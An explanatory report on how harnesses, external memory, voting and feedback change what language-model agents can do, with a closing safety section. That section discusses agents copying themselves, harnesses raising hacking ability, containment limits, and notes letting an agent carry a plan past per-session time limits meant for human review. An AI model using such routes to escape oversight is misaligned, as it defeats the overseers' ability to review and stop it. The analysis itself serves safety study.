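Sinha and colleagues also tested whether p stays constant during a run. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with an assigned number. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "house" is 42 and "river" is −17, the total after those two words is 25. The task required no planning and no knowledge from outside the prompt.

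Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If its success rate had been constant, it would have been only about 95% per turn, so the rate must have fallen during the run.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so the length of the text explains part of the drop. Qiao and colleagues cite a possible reason from Mudarisov and colleagues (2025), who found that attention tends to become nearly uniform as the input grows. Accuracy also fell further the more mistakes the artificial history contained. This may be because models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, and a history full of errors makes further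 errors more likely.

When a system reads back its own output, a wrong total makes the next sum wrong and also makes a new mistake more likely. Larger models were still more likely to make new mistakes after an error, but models that wrote a chain of thought before each answer were not.

Chain of thought also allowed much longer runs within a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four additions in one turn. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 over 2,100. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing 2,100 steps correctly, it made about one error in 3,000 steps. The leading models have changed several times since these 2025 results, but that error rate would still be far too high for a million steps.

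### Voting, and when it fails

Engineers have long built reliable machines from unreliable parts by repeating work and comparing the results. Suppose a model makes an error in 1% of steps, and we ask it three times and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two answers are wrong. Even if wrong answers always agree with each other, the probability of this is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

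or 0.03%. The chance of getting through 10,000 steps rises from practically nothing to about 5%.

This calculation assumes that the three answers go wrong independently. Suppose instead that one step in 1,000 has a confusing prompt that the model always answers wrongly, and that the remaining errors are independent. The model still makes errors in 1% of steps overall, but a majority of three is now wrong in about 0.12% of them, four times as often as before. The chance of completing 10,000 steps without an error falls to about four in a million. Taking the majority of a hundred answers instead of three would not bring the error rate below 0.1%. If the model is deterministic, it gives the same answer every time it gets the same prompt, so voting does not reduce errors at all.

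Sinha and colleagues found that combining several outputs did not match the gains from a larger model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had far more success with voting in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, where they broke the task into much smaller pieces than usual and voted on every piece.

Meyerson and colleagues used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. They report that leading models that wrote out all the moves themselves usually succeeded with five or six disks and almost never with more.

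Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, makes a separate request to a model for every move. Each request contains only what the model needs for that move, so neither a long history nor earlier mistakes can distract it. A program then extracts from the model's answer the move and the information for the next request. This is close to Schuurmans's loop, but he checked every prompt beforehand, which nobody could do here because the puzzle has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, legal arrangements of the disks.

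For each move, MAKER keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the correct answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives an error rate of about one in a million per move and a 34% chance of completing all the moves. A lead of four raises this chance to 99% and takes only about 4.1 requests per move on average, because the first four answers usually agree. A simple majority of three would leave more than 300 wrong moves.

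The formula also shows that voting can do harm. If the correct answer has a probability of only 40% at some step, requiring a lead of four votes reduces its chance of winning to about 16%. A few such steps make a million-step task almost certain to fail. Meyerson and colleagues therefore require steps small enough that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. They also discard answers with signs of trouble, such as the wrong format, because a model that gets the format wrong may have got the move wrong too. This is meant especially to reduce correlated errors.

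MAKER completed the 20-disk puzzle without a single error, and Meyerson and colleagues report that relatively small models without extended reasoning were good enough. This result is strong evidence that a loop can carry out a very long procedure reliably. However, people supplied much of that procedure. They decided that one move would be one step, wrote the prompt template and the program that passes information from one step to the next, and chose the voting rule. The paper takes the definition of a step as given and leaves open how to divide a task well. Most real projects don't come divided into a million small steps, each with one correct answer that a program can compare exactly.

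### The price of a simulated step

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it processes, one multiplication and one addition. Each of Schuurmans's prompts has about 1,700 characters, many of them punctuation marks, which probably makes about 1,000 tokens. One step of U(15,2) on a model with 540 billion parameters therefore takes about

2 × 540 billion × 1,000 ≈ 10¹⁵ operations.

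An ordinary processor needs perhaps ten instructions for the same step. It looks up an entry in a small table, stores a symbol and adds or subtracts 1. The language model uses about a hundred trillion times as many operations.

A better implementation could process the 13 worked examples at the start only once and keep the results, because they are the same in every prompt. The model would then process only the last few lines and its own short answer, perhaps 70 tokens in all, which would reduce the work to a little under 10¹⁴ operations.

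Without this saving, hardware that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would simulate one step per second. A million steps would take nearly 12 days, compared with a few thousandths of a second on a laptop. Running another Turing machine's program on U(15,2) is even slower, because t steps of the original machine can take on the order of t⁶ steps. Ignoring constant factors, 100 steps could become 10¹² calls to the language model, which would take about 30,000 years at one call per second.

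A smaller model needs much less computation. Hou and colleagues' transformer takes about 3 × 10¹⁰ operations to write out the next version of a 100-symbol tape. But the number of operations grows with the length of the tape, because the model copies every symbol to change one or two. In their format, adding two 100-digit numbers takes about 16,000 tokens. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that such long and cumbersome chains of thought may not be useful in practice.

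Making the steps reliable also adds to the cost. With an error rate of 1% and a lead of four votes, the 20-disk puzzle takes about 4.3 million requests, whereas a few lines of Python can list all the moves in about a second. Meyerson and colleagues agree that code can solve the puzzle and say they chose it to study long runs. When a step follows a known exact rule, an agent should normally write a program and run it. Calling a model is worth paying for when nobody can state the rule, for example when the repair agent has to guess which of several hundred files contains the rounding error.

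## Measuring what memory and feedback add in practice

Suppose the repair agent fixes 70 of 100 faulty programs, while the same language model fixes only 40 when it is called once per program and must answer immediately. The agent has a notes file and test results, but it also calls the model thirty times per program. We can't tell from the two scores whether the memory, the feedback or the extra computing caused the improvement.

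### The design of a fair test

A fair test uses the same model throughout, removes one component at a time and gives every version the same total computation. For the repair agent, such a test compares four versions: with both notes and test results, with only notes, with only test results, and with neither. If each version may use 200,000 tokens per program, the version with neither can use them for a long chain of thought or for many independent attempts followed by a vote.

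All four versions are necessary because the effects of memory and feedback can depend on each other. Suppose the agent repairs 45 programs with neither, 47 with notes alone, 55 with test results alone and 70 with both. The notes help it repair 2 more programs when it can't run tests and 15 more when it can, perhaps because test results are the most useful thing to write down. The model matters too, because a harness that helps one model may hinder another.

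It is hard to compare systems at equal computation. A token takes more computation on a large model than on a small one, and models usually process input tokens more efficiently than they generate output tokens. Monetary cost is a convenient common measure, but it depends on what providers charge. Elapsed time depends on details such as whether the harness makes its calls one after another or in parallel.

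Removing the notes also shortens the prompt, which can change accuracy by itself. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes after a long history even when everything in it was correct. Also testing the agent with equally long but irrelevant notes would show whether it benefits from what the notes contain.

A harness may also succeed because of the people who built it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a test with Duke University on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar computer games. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score mostly reflects the builders' knowledge of how to play the known game.

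The answer key can leak into the system too. Researchers sometimes give a model eight attempts and count a problem as solved if any of them is right. This is a reasonable way to find out what the model can produce, but a user without the answer key wouldn't know which attempt to trust.

### Arithmetic with a stored expression

Qiao and colleagues tested the agent design from their universality proof on 1,300 arithmetic expressions, 100 for each of 13 lengths between 1 and 30 operators. In the version without a loop, the model received the whole expression in one request and could reason in writing before it answered.

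The agent stored the expression outside the context window and shortened it one operation at a time. One call to the model chose the next operation, a program extracted that operation with its two numbers, a second call calculated the result, and the program put the result back into the stored expression. For 15/5 + 19/3, the model first chose 15/5 and calculated 3, so the expression became 3 + 19/3. It then chose 19/3, which it left as a fraction, and finally added the two to get 28/3, for a total of six calls. The program did not choose operations, calculate results or check them, so the loop supplied memory without external feedback.

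With 30 operators, the agent beat the single answer by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. Each score comes from only 100 expressions, so the differences have a margin of error of up to about 14 points. All three exceed it, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them. On short expressions, the agent sometimes did no better than the single answer, or did worse. When a model can already add three numbers reliably, the agent's extra steps only add chances for error.

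Qiao and colleagues broke down the failures of GLM4.5-air over all 1,300 expressions:

| | Single answer | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong format, or cut off by the length limit | 11 | 90 |
| Mathematical mistakes | 341 | 126 |
| All failures | 352 | 216 |
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 83.4% |

Of the agent's 126 mathematical mistakes, 60 came from doing operations in the wrong order and 66 from calculating wrongly. The researchers attribute all 90 format failures to the experimental conditions or to the model's weakness at following instructions exactly. These failures still count against the loop, because it requires the agent to get the format right 60 times for an expression with 30 operators, whereas a single answer has to be in the right format only once.

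The agent would need 28,200 calls to complete every expression, so its 216 failures amount to roughly one per 130 calls. If that rate were constant, the agent would have about a 63% chance of making 60 calls without a failure.

The experiment did not give the two versions equal computation. The single answer was limited to 1,024 tokens, and each of the agent's calls to 512. Both versions had the same total limit for an expression with one operator, but for 30 operators the agent could write up to 30,720 tokens, 30 times as many as the single answer. The 1,024-token limit probably did little harm to GLM4.5-air, because it cut off at most 11 of the single answers.

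The agent's advantage doesn't seem to come simply from having more chances either. In a further test, GLM4.5-air and Qwen3-8B had eight attempts at each expression, and the accuracy of the single answers still fell towards zero on long expressions. With one attempt at each of the longest expressions, the agent with GLM4.5-air was 35 points ahead, so it must have solved at least 35% of them. A stronger comparison would be a single answer of up to 30,000 tokens in which the model writes out the shortened expression after every operation, but the researchers do not report such a test.

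The agent also differs from Hou and colleagues' transformer in more than its memory. It chooses an operation and calculates it in separate steps, and a program copies the rest of the expression without error, while the transformer had to do this copying itself. A test in which the model had to rewrite the stored expression after each operation would show how much of the gain came from the program's perfect copying.

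### Texts that don't fit in the window

External memory should matter most when the input is longer than the model's context window. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that stores the user's text as a variable in a Python session. The model sees only a description of this variable, with its length and a short extract. It writes code to search or split the text, and the code can call a language model on any piece, thousands of times in a loop if necessary. The results stay in variables, and only a short part of what the code prints goes back into the model's window. The model keeps writing code until the code sets the variable for the final answer.

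A system that can run Python is Turing-complete whatever its model does, so only experiments can show what this arrangement is worth. Zhang and colleagues tried it on four kinds of task with GPT-5, which has a window of 272,000 tokens:

- multiple-choice questions about collections of program code, with 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens
- questions that require combining facts from several of 1,000 documents, with 6 to 11 million tokens in all
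- OOLONG, in which the model has to classify nearly every line of a text of 131,000 tokens and combine the results
- OOLONG-Pairs, a version with 32,000 tokens in which the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries

The scores in the next table are out of 100. For the pairs, the score combines the share of listed entries that are correct with the share of correct entries that are listed. OpenCode is an ordinary coding agent.

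| Version | Code | Documents | OOLONG | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24 | 0 | 44 | 0.1 |
| Agent that summarises as the window fills | 58 | 70.5 | 46 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, with the text in a file | 64 | 94 | 52 | 4.8 |
| Text in a variable, no calls on pieces | 58 | 88 | 36 | 43.9 |
| Text in a variable, with calls on pieces | 62 | 91.3 | 56 | 58 |

The last two rows come close to a fair test because the only planned difference between them is whether the code may call a language model. On the documents, GPT-5 alone scored zero because the text didn't fit in its window. Storing the text outside the window raised the score to 88, and letting the code call a language model added only about three points. OpenCode scored slightly higher still, so having some way to access the text mattered most.

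OOLONG fits comfortably in GPT-5's context window, and adding external storage alone lowered the model's score from 44 to 36. A program can't easily classify sentences by meaning. Zhang and colleagues saw another model, Qwen3-Coder, resort to keyword rules when it could not call a language model on each line. With both storage and these calls, GPT-5 scored 56. The task set has only 50 tasks, so this 12-point gain over GPT-5 alone is equivalent to six tasks.

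The benefit is clearest on the pairs task. The text fills less than an eighth of GPT-5's context window, but the model alone got almost nothing right. Storing intermediate results in variables and comparing them with code raised the score to 43.9, and adding model calls on pieces of the text raised it to 58. When those calls could start further calls, up to three levels deep, the score reached 76. The set has only 20 questions, but the differences are very large.

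More levels of calls did not help every model. Qwen3-Coder scored 66 on the code questions without calls on pieces, and 56, 54 and 44 with one, two and three levels. Zhang and colleagues attribute the generally worse results at greater depth to the model's frequent syntax errors, which can recur at each further level.

Some of the paper's comparisons with rival systems are less fair. The summarising agent used GPT-5-nano for its summaries to save money, while the new system used the larger GPT-5-mini for its calls on pieces of the input. Part of the reported 26% median advantage over summarising may therefore come from the weaker summariser. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran on Claude Opus 4.1, so that comparison changes the model as well as the harness.

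The versions also differ in cost. On OOLONG, GPT-5 alone cost an average of $0.14 per task and the system with calls on pieces cost $0.43, so asking GPT-5 three times and combining the answers would have cost about the same as using the system. On the pairs, the costs were $0.16 and $0.33, but asking GPT-5 twice would hardly improve a score of 0.1. For the documents, the system cost $0.99 per question, while Zhang and colleagues estimate that having GPT-5-mini read all the text would cost between $1.50 and $2.75. The system costs less there because its code never shows most of the text to a model.

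In a test with texts of different lengths, the system consistently outperformed GPT-5 only on texts longer than about 16,000 tokens. As with arithmetic, the extra components may not help with short inputs.

The same loop can also change how well a model reasons about problems with many connected parts. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on a set of such problems, first alone, then with the loop, and then with the loop and written hints on how to divide the problem:

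| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | With the loop | With the loop and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| All | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

Performance fell sharply in mathematics and computer science, which the average does not show. The hints restored it, so much of the loop's success there depended on a method for dividing the work, which people supplied. The very large gain in chess may come more from Python than from memory, since a short program can track a board and try out moves. Testing a version that could run code but kept nothing between calls would help separate the two effects.

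Models can also learn to use such a memory better. Zhang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of a larger model working in the loop, taken from unrelated tasks. Its scores in the loop rose by a median of 28%, and it ran more than three times as fast because it made fewer mistakes. A poor result from a model that has never used a particular memory may therefore be weak evidence of how much the memory could help after training.

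### One model, two harnesses

The most public dispute about what a harness adds was over ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games designed by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The games have no instructions, and the player has to find out by trial and error what the controls do and what the goal is. A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people, so it can finish a game and still lose points for wasted moves.

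OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The harness kept the model's earlier moves and brief notes on them, but not the plans behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

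OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings from its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and the other summarised old text instead of dropping it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens, partly because it no longer had to work out the game again before each move. OpenAI did not publish separate scores for the two settings, so we can't say how much each contributed. OpenAI also had an interest in a higher score, though it did not invent the settings for this benchmark.

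François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted the settings on those grounds. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that every customer can use. He says that using different settings for different providers creates a parity problem, but he finds this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

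In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every provider, and lets the model choose notes to carry forward during a game. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for games that are not public:

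| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

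The scores usually quoted, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best for each harness and come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at "max" to about 80 at "low". The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness beat Astra with maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

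Extra computing can't explain this gain, because the better harness cost less at every level. For the combinations of game and effort that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. With equal budgets, the better harness could therefore have done more work.

ARC Prize reports each score from a single run. The Standard harness scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort, which may be partly chance, and the small differences between the Provider Adapter scores are probably noise. But the gap between the two harnesses is at least 36 points at all six effort levels, which is too consistent to be chance.

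Astra could take notes in the Standard harness too, so these results compare different kinds of memory rather than a model with memory and one without. It developed a compact notation for its notes, with entries such as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` to record a sequence of moves. The Provider Adapter harness also differs in two ways, by keeping the hidden reasoning and by summarising, and ARC Prize reports no test that adds only one of them.

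OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and summaries. The Standard harness removes something Astra has learned to rely on, so Astra's lower score may partly reflect an unfamiliar form of memory. The score of a model trained to keep its own notes might drop much less.

The two harnesses are probably in the same class when agents are classified by their memory. In both, Astra's memory has to fit in a fixed-size window, as notes in one and as retained reasoning and summaries in the other, so both systems are finite automata as far as ARC Prize's descriptions show. The difference of 36 points or more comes entirely from how well the system works within that class.

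ARC Prize concludes that the Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model performs with the features its provider designed for it. ARC Prize will publish both scores, clearly labeled. It does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, and it still believes that a future one should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

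News reports nevertheless mixed scores from the two harnesses. The most widely shared comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which The Next Web criticises while admitting that it had made the same comparison. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but Astra's further gain from 62.7% to 99.9% came from the harness rather than the new model.

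These notes last for only one game. Testing whether an agent benefits from keeping notes from one task to the next would require a long series of related tasks. The repair agent could, for example, fix the same 100 programs from one company three times, first with all its earlier notes, then with an empty file for each program, and then with notes from a different company. Old notes could easily do harm if the company had since changed its code.

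### Self-review and external feedback

The arithmetic agent and a model playing a game both receive their earlier results as input, but only the game provides external feedback. It responds to every action with a new picture, which may contradict the model's prediction. The arithmetic agent received no information about whether a result was right.

In self-review, a model checks its own answer for mistakes without outside help. This can work when checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, multiplying 89 by 97 is easier than finding the factors of 8,633. But a model that misinterpreted the question may well misinterpret it again during the review.

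Self-review can also spoil correct answers. If a model answers a fraction a of its questions correctly, and the review corrects a fraction f of the wrong answers but spoils a fraction s of the right ones, accuracy afterwards is

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f.

If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and then reviews its answers, correcting 30% of the wrong ones gains 30 right answers. But if the review also changes 5% of the right answers to wrong ones, it loses 45, and accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%. A more accurate model needs a more careful review, because it has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to lose.

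Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that when models reviewed their answers to reasoning questions without outside information, accuracy did not improve and often fell. They attributed some earlier successes to researchers using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which kept it from changing right answers to wrong ones. They also found that a debate between several copies of a model did no better than a simple vote among the same number of independent answers.

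The models in that study are now several generations old, and the "cannot" in its title is too strong for current ones. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, and these models often check and revise their work before they answer. That doesn't show how much a separate round of review would add. A test would have to give the model without review as many tokens for its answer as the model with review uses for answering and reviewing combined.

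An external check can prevent revisions from spoiling good answers, because the harness can keep only the revisions that pass. AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, uses such checks to improve computer programs. People supply a starting program and an evaluation program. Language models propose changes, the evaluation program runs and scores each new version, and a database stores the results. Later prompts include some of the successful versions, so the models can build on them.

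AlphaEvolve combines feedback with memory by scoring the programs its language models write and storing improved ones in a database. To test what the memory adds, its developers kept giving the models the same starting program instead of the improved ones, and the results were worse. The scores are therefore more useful when the system also stores the programs that received them. But people have to write the program that measures success, and a mistake in it would misdirect the whole search.

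A model can sometimes build part of the check itself. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat, and predict the patrols. It based its predictions on its own theory of the rules and wrote another program to compare them with what happened in the game.

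## Judging the safety consequences

Developers test language models before release, but customers later put them into harnesses that the developers have never seen. If a better harness can raise a model's score on puzzle games by dozens of points, another might also improve its ability to break into computers. A mistake or harmful instruction stored in the external memory may also affect everything the agent does afterwards.

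### Ability added after training

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) set out an early version of the first concern. They collected methods that improve a model after its initial training, such as tools, prompting techniques, better fine-tuning data, ways of choosing among several answers, and "scaffolding", which is roughly what this report calls a harness.

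To compare these methods, they estimated a compute-equivalent gain for each. If a model trained with C operations performs as well with an enhancement as an unenhanced model trained with C′ operations, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improves performance as much as five times the training compute would.

One example is an external memory, a database that the model searches for passages similar to the text it is continuing and uses to predict the next token. On one dataset, a model with 172 million parameters and this memory outperformed a model with 7.5 billion parameters and no memory. Both had trained on the same amount of text, so matching the improvement with a larger model would have taken at least 43 times the training compute. Adding the memory took less than 3.3% of the original training compute. On two other datasets, the memory made almost no difference.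 The model can't write to the database, so its ability can improve a lot without the growing, rewritable memory that universality requires.

An agent built on GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a set of programming problems, although GPT-4 had taken an estimated ten times as much compute to train. The agent used about 80 times as much compute per problem as a single answer would. This is poor evidence for the value of memory or feedback, because the extra compute might explain the result. But someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't care which component helps, so a safety test doesn't have to separate their effects.

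Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5 and some above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues took all their data from other people's papers, and they have little confidence in any single estimate. Researchers may choose benchmarks that favor their own methods, and the gain from chain of thought was smaller with data from more recent models. Davidson and colleagues couldn't calculate a gain for many agents, because no bare model can do tasks like operating laboratory equipment.

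### Testing the system that people will use

Davidson and colleagues recommend that testers look for dangerous abilities with the best enhancements available, and treat the result as a lower bound because somebody may find a better enhancement later. They also suggest that developers leave a safety buffer by taking precautions before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous. In 2023, for example, Anthropic counted a task as passed if its model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a danger threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks.

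A developer may need a smaller buffer if it can watch how customers use the model and stop risky enhancements. It can't do this once anyone can download the weights.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, contains similar ideas. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter concerns only the most advanced models. Developers who sign it commit to the following, among other things:

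- They test a model with harnesses and tools equivalent to those they expect people to use with it, and with at least the skill of the people likely to misuse it.
- They keep a safety margin that allows for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and for improvements after the tests.
- They update their safety report if new tools, more computing per answer or new uses undermine their reasons for considering the risk acceptable. If the developer itself is releasing such a change, it has to finish the update first.

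According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission was due to begin enforcement on August 2, 2026, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the published testing methods of eight developers with the code. It lists methods including flexible token limits in tests of hacking ability, and five attempts at each task in tests related to weapons of mass destruction. Counting any success in five attempts is often the better measure for a safety test, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, though it can overstate how useful a model is to an ordinary user.

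Nobody can test a harness that doesn't exist yet, so the size of the safety margin is partly a guess. The AI Act has another weakness, because its main threshold for the strictest rules is the amount of compute used in training. A new harness uses no training compute, so it could make a model just below the threshold more capable than one just above it without automatically bringing the first model under those rules.

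### Competence matters more than universality

The argument for testing whole systems doesn't depend on Turing-completeness, which is easy to achieve. A table of 29 answers is enough in Schuurmans's loop, and even untrained networks can achieve it. A Turing-complete agent could in principle run a password-stealing program, but so could any laptop, and somebody would have to write the program first. An agent becomes more dangerous when it can work out such a program by itself and carry out a long plan without ruining it.

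Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 study that tested four agents on the kinds of task they would need to do to copy themselves and survive on their own. The agents could generally find a password in a file system, but none could create a Bitcoin wallet. The agents already had a loop around the model, but they were not competent enough for the harder tasks.

In *Scaffolded LLMs natural language computers* (2023), Beren Millidge likewise describes a language model with a harness and a memory as a general-purpose computer "in theory", and sees its unreliable individual steps as the main obstacle to building anything elaborate on it. The undated forum article *What is scaffolding* mentions predictions that harnesses would rapidly make language models much more capable, and says this had not happened by the time of writing. Those observations date quickly, because the same harness becomes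 more effective with a better model.

In Sinha and colleagues' formula, a small gain in reliability per step greatly improves the chance of finishing a long plan. A memory that prevents some mistakes can therefore make a nearly hopeless plan realistic, even if the agent remains a finite automaton.

Poor reliability is also limited protection, because an agent may be able to try many times. An agent with a 99% success rate per step completes a 700-step plan only about once in 1,100 attempts, but over 1,000 independent attempts it has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters for attacks that people can repeat cheaply and unnoticed. If the first failure would alert the victim, the success rate of a single attempt matters more.

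### Rice's theorem and the containment argument

One safety argument does depend on universality. If an agent can run any program, no algorithm can always tell in advance whether the agent will do something harmful. The argument rests on a theorem that the logician Henry Rice proved in the 1950s.

Rice's theorem is about properties of what a program does, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines, which a computer can easily check.

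The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever outputs the word PAY. For any Turing machine M, we could write a program that first runs M on a blank tape, ignores the result and then outputs PAY. It outputs PAY exactly when M halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to an AI far more intelligent than any human in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021). In their version, the program harms people, rather than outputting PAY, after M halts, so no algorithm can recognise every harmful program. They assume that a superintelligence could run every program that a universal Turing machine can, on input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that strict containment is impossible because containment would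 require simulating such a program to find out what it will do.

The mathematics is sound, but it applies equally to ordinary software. No algorithm can tell, for every possible accounting program, whether the program will ever pay the same invoice twice. Companies still use accounting software because they don't need a checker that works for every program. A programmer can prove that one particular program never pays twice. A checker can also approve only the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest. Rice's theorem implies that such a checker will reject some safe programs too, but that may be acceptable.

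Containing a program also doesn't always require predicting what it will do. The software that makes the payments can reject any invoice number already in its records, whatever the accounting program does. An agent's harness can similarly block an action when the agent attempts it, but only if the harness can recognise the action as harmful, which is often much harder than comparing invoice numbers.

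The halting problem shows that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Some writers draw stronger conclusions from it. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) takes it to show that computers are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them". This is false for many algorithms. For example, if a program consists only of the command "print 4", a computer can tell without running it that it will print 4 and stop.

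The argument also overstates how much memory matters. A model with a fixed context window and no external memory can read only finitely many texts, so in principle we could decide any question about its answers by trying them all. In practice this is impossible, because there are 10^5,000,000 possible texts. Adding unlimited memory makes some of these questions undecidable, but safety testers need methods other than exhaustive search in both cases.

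### What time limits and proven parts change

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that nobody can check whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy a given standard. They propose building AI systems only from operations already proved to be aligned, and they want every system to be guaranteed to stop after a finite number of steps.

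Knowing that a program stops on every input is not enough, in general, to determine whether it will ever produce a particular output. For example, a program could take a number n, run a fixed Turing machine M for n steps, and output PAY if M has halted by then and WAIT otherwise. This program stops for every n, but it outputs PAY for some n exactly if M eventually halts. No algorithm can decide for every M whether it halts, so none can decide for every program of this kind whether it will ever output PAY.

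A fixed time limit makes the question decidable in theory. In 1,000 steps, a Turing machine can read at most 1,000 squares of its tape, so only a finite number of different inputs matter. But if the input consists of 0s and 1s, there are about 10³⁰¹ ways to fill those squares, so testers can't try every case.

A time limit makes an agent stop before it has done too much, so that a person can review its work. External memory can defeat this purpose. An agent that must stop after an hour can leave a note that lets the next session continue the same plan, as Turing's worker did by writing instructions before each break. The computation as a whole may then run for months, even though every session ends on time. To limit the whole computation, developers would also have to limit what passes from one session to the next.

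Parts that are each proven safe can still be unsafe in combination. For example, reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be harmless alone, but together they can leak the file. Some properties do hold for every combination. If no single operation can delete a file, no sequence of operations can delete one either. Melo and colleagues' proposal needs a definition of alignment that also holds for every combination. It also needs somebody to state human values precisely enough for a proof, which may be harder than the proof itself.

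### Readable memory

External memory has an important safety advantage if it is text that people can read. In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023), Seth Herd argued that agents built around language models deserved serious attention from alignment researchers, and he considered it a great advantage that much of their reasoning is in English. A person or another program can read an agent's plan in its notes file and stop the agent before it acts.

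Millidge makes the more limited claim that the rules managing the memory are easy to understand and replace. He calls the language model itself an inscrutable black box, so reading the notes doesn't explain why the model wrote them.

The strongest reason to trust stored text is that the agent depends on it. In Schuurmans's loop, only the contents of the dictionary pass from one cycle to the next, so someone who reads the whole dictionary has all the information that determines the rest of the computation. If an agent with a notes file has no other lasting memory, it can't pursue a plan for a week unless the notes contain that plan in some form.

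The contents of external memory may be very hard to understand even when they are fully visible. Every 0 and 1 on the tape of U(15,2) can be seen, but almost nobody could work out what the program does by reading them one by one.

Text in ordinary English can mislead as well. The essay *Scaffolded LLMs less obvious concerns* argues that it is too early to be optimistic about agents using natural language internally, partly because a model may interpret a phrase differently from a human reader. A note such as "clean up the accounts" could mean correcting errors or deleting records. If the agent also edits its own prompts, phrases may gradually take on meanings that only make sense within the system.

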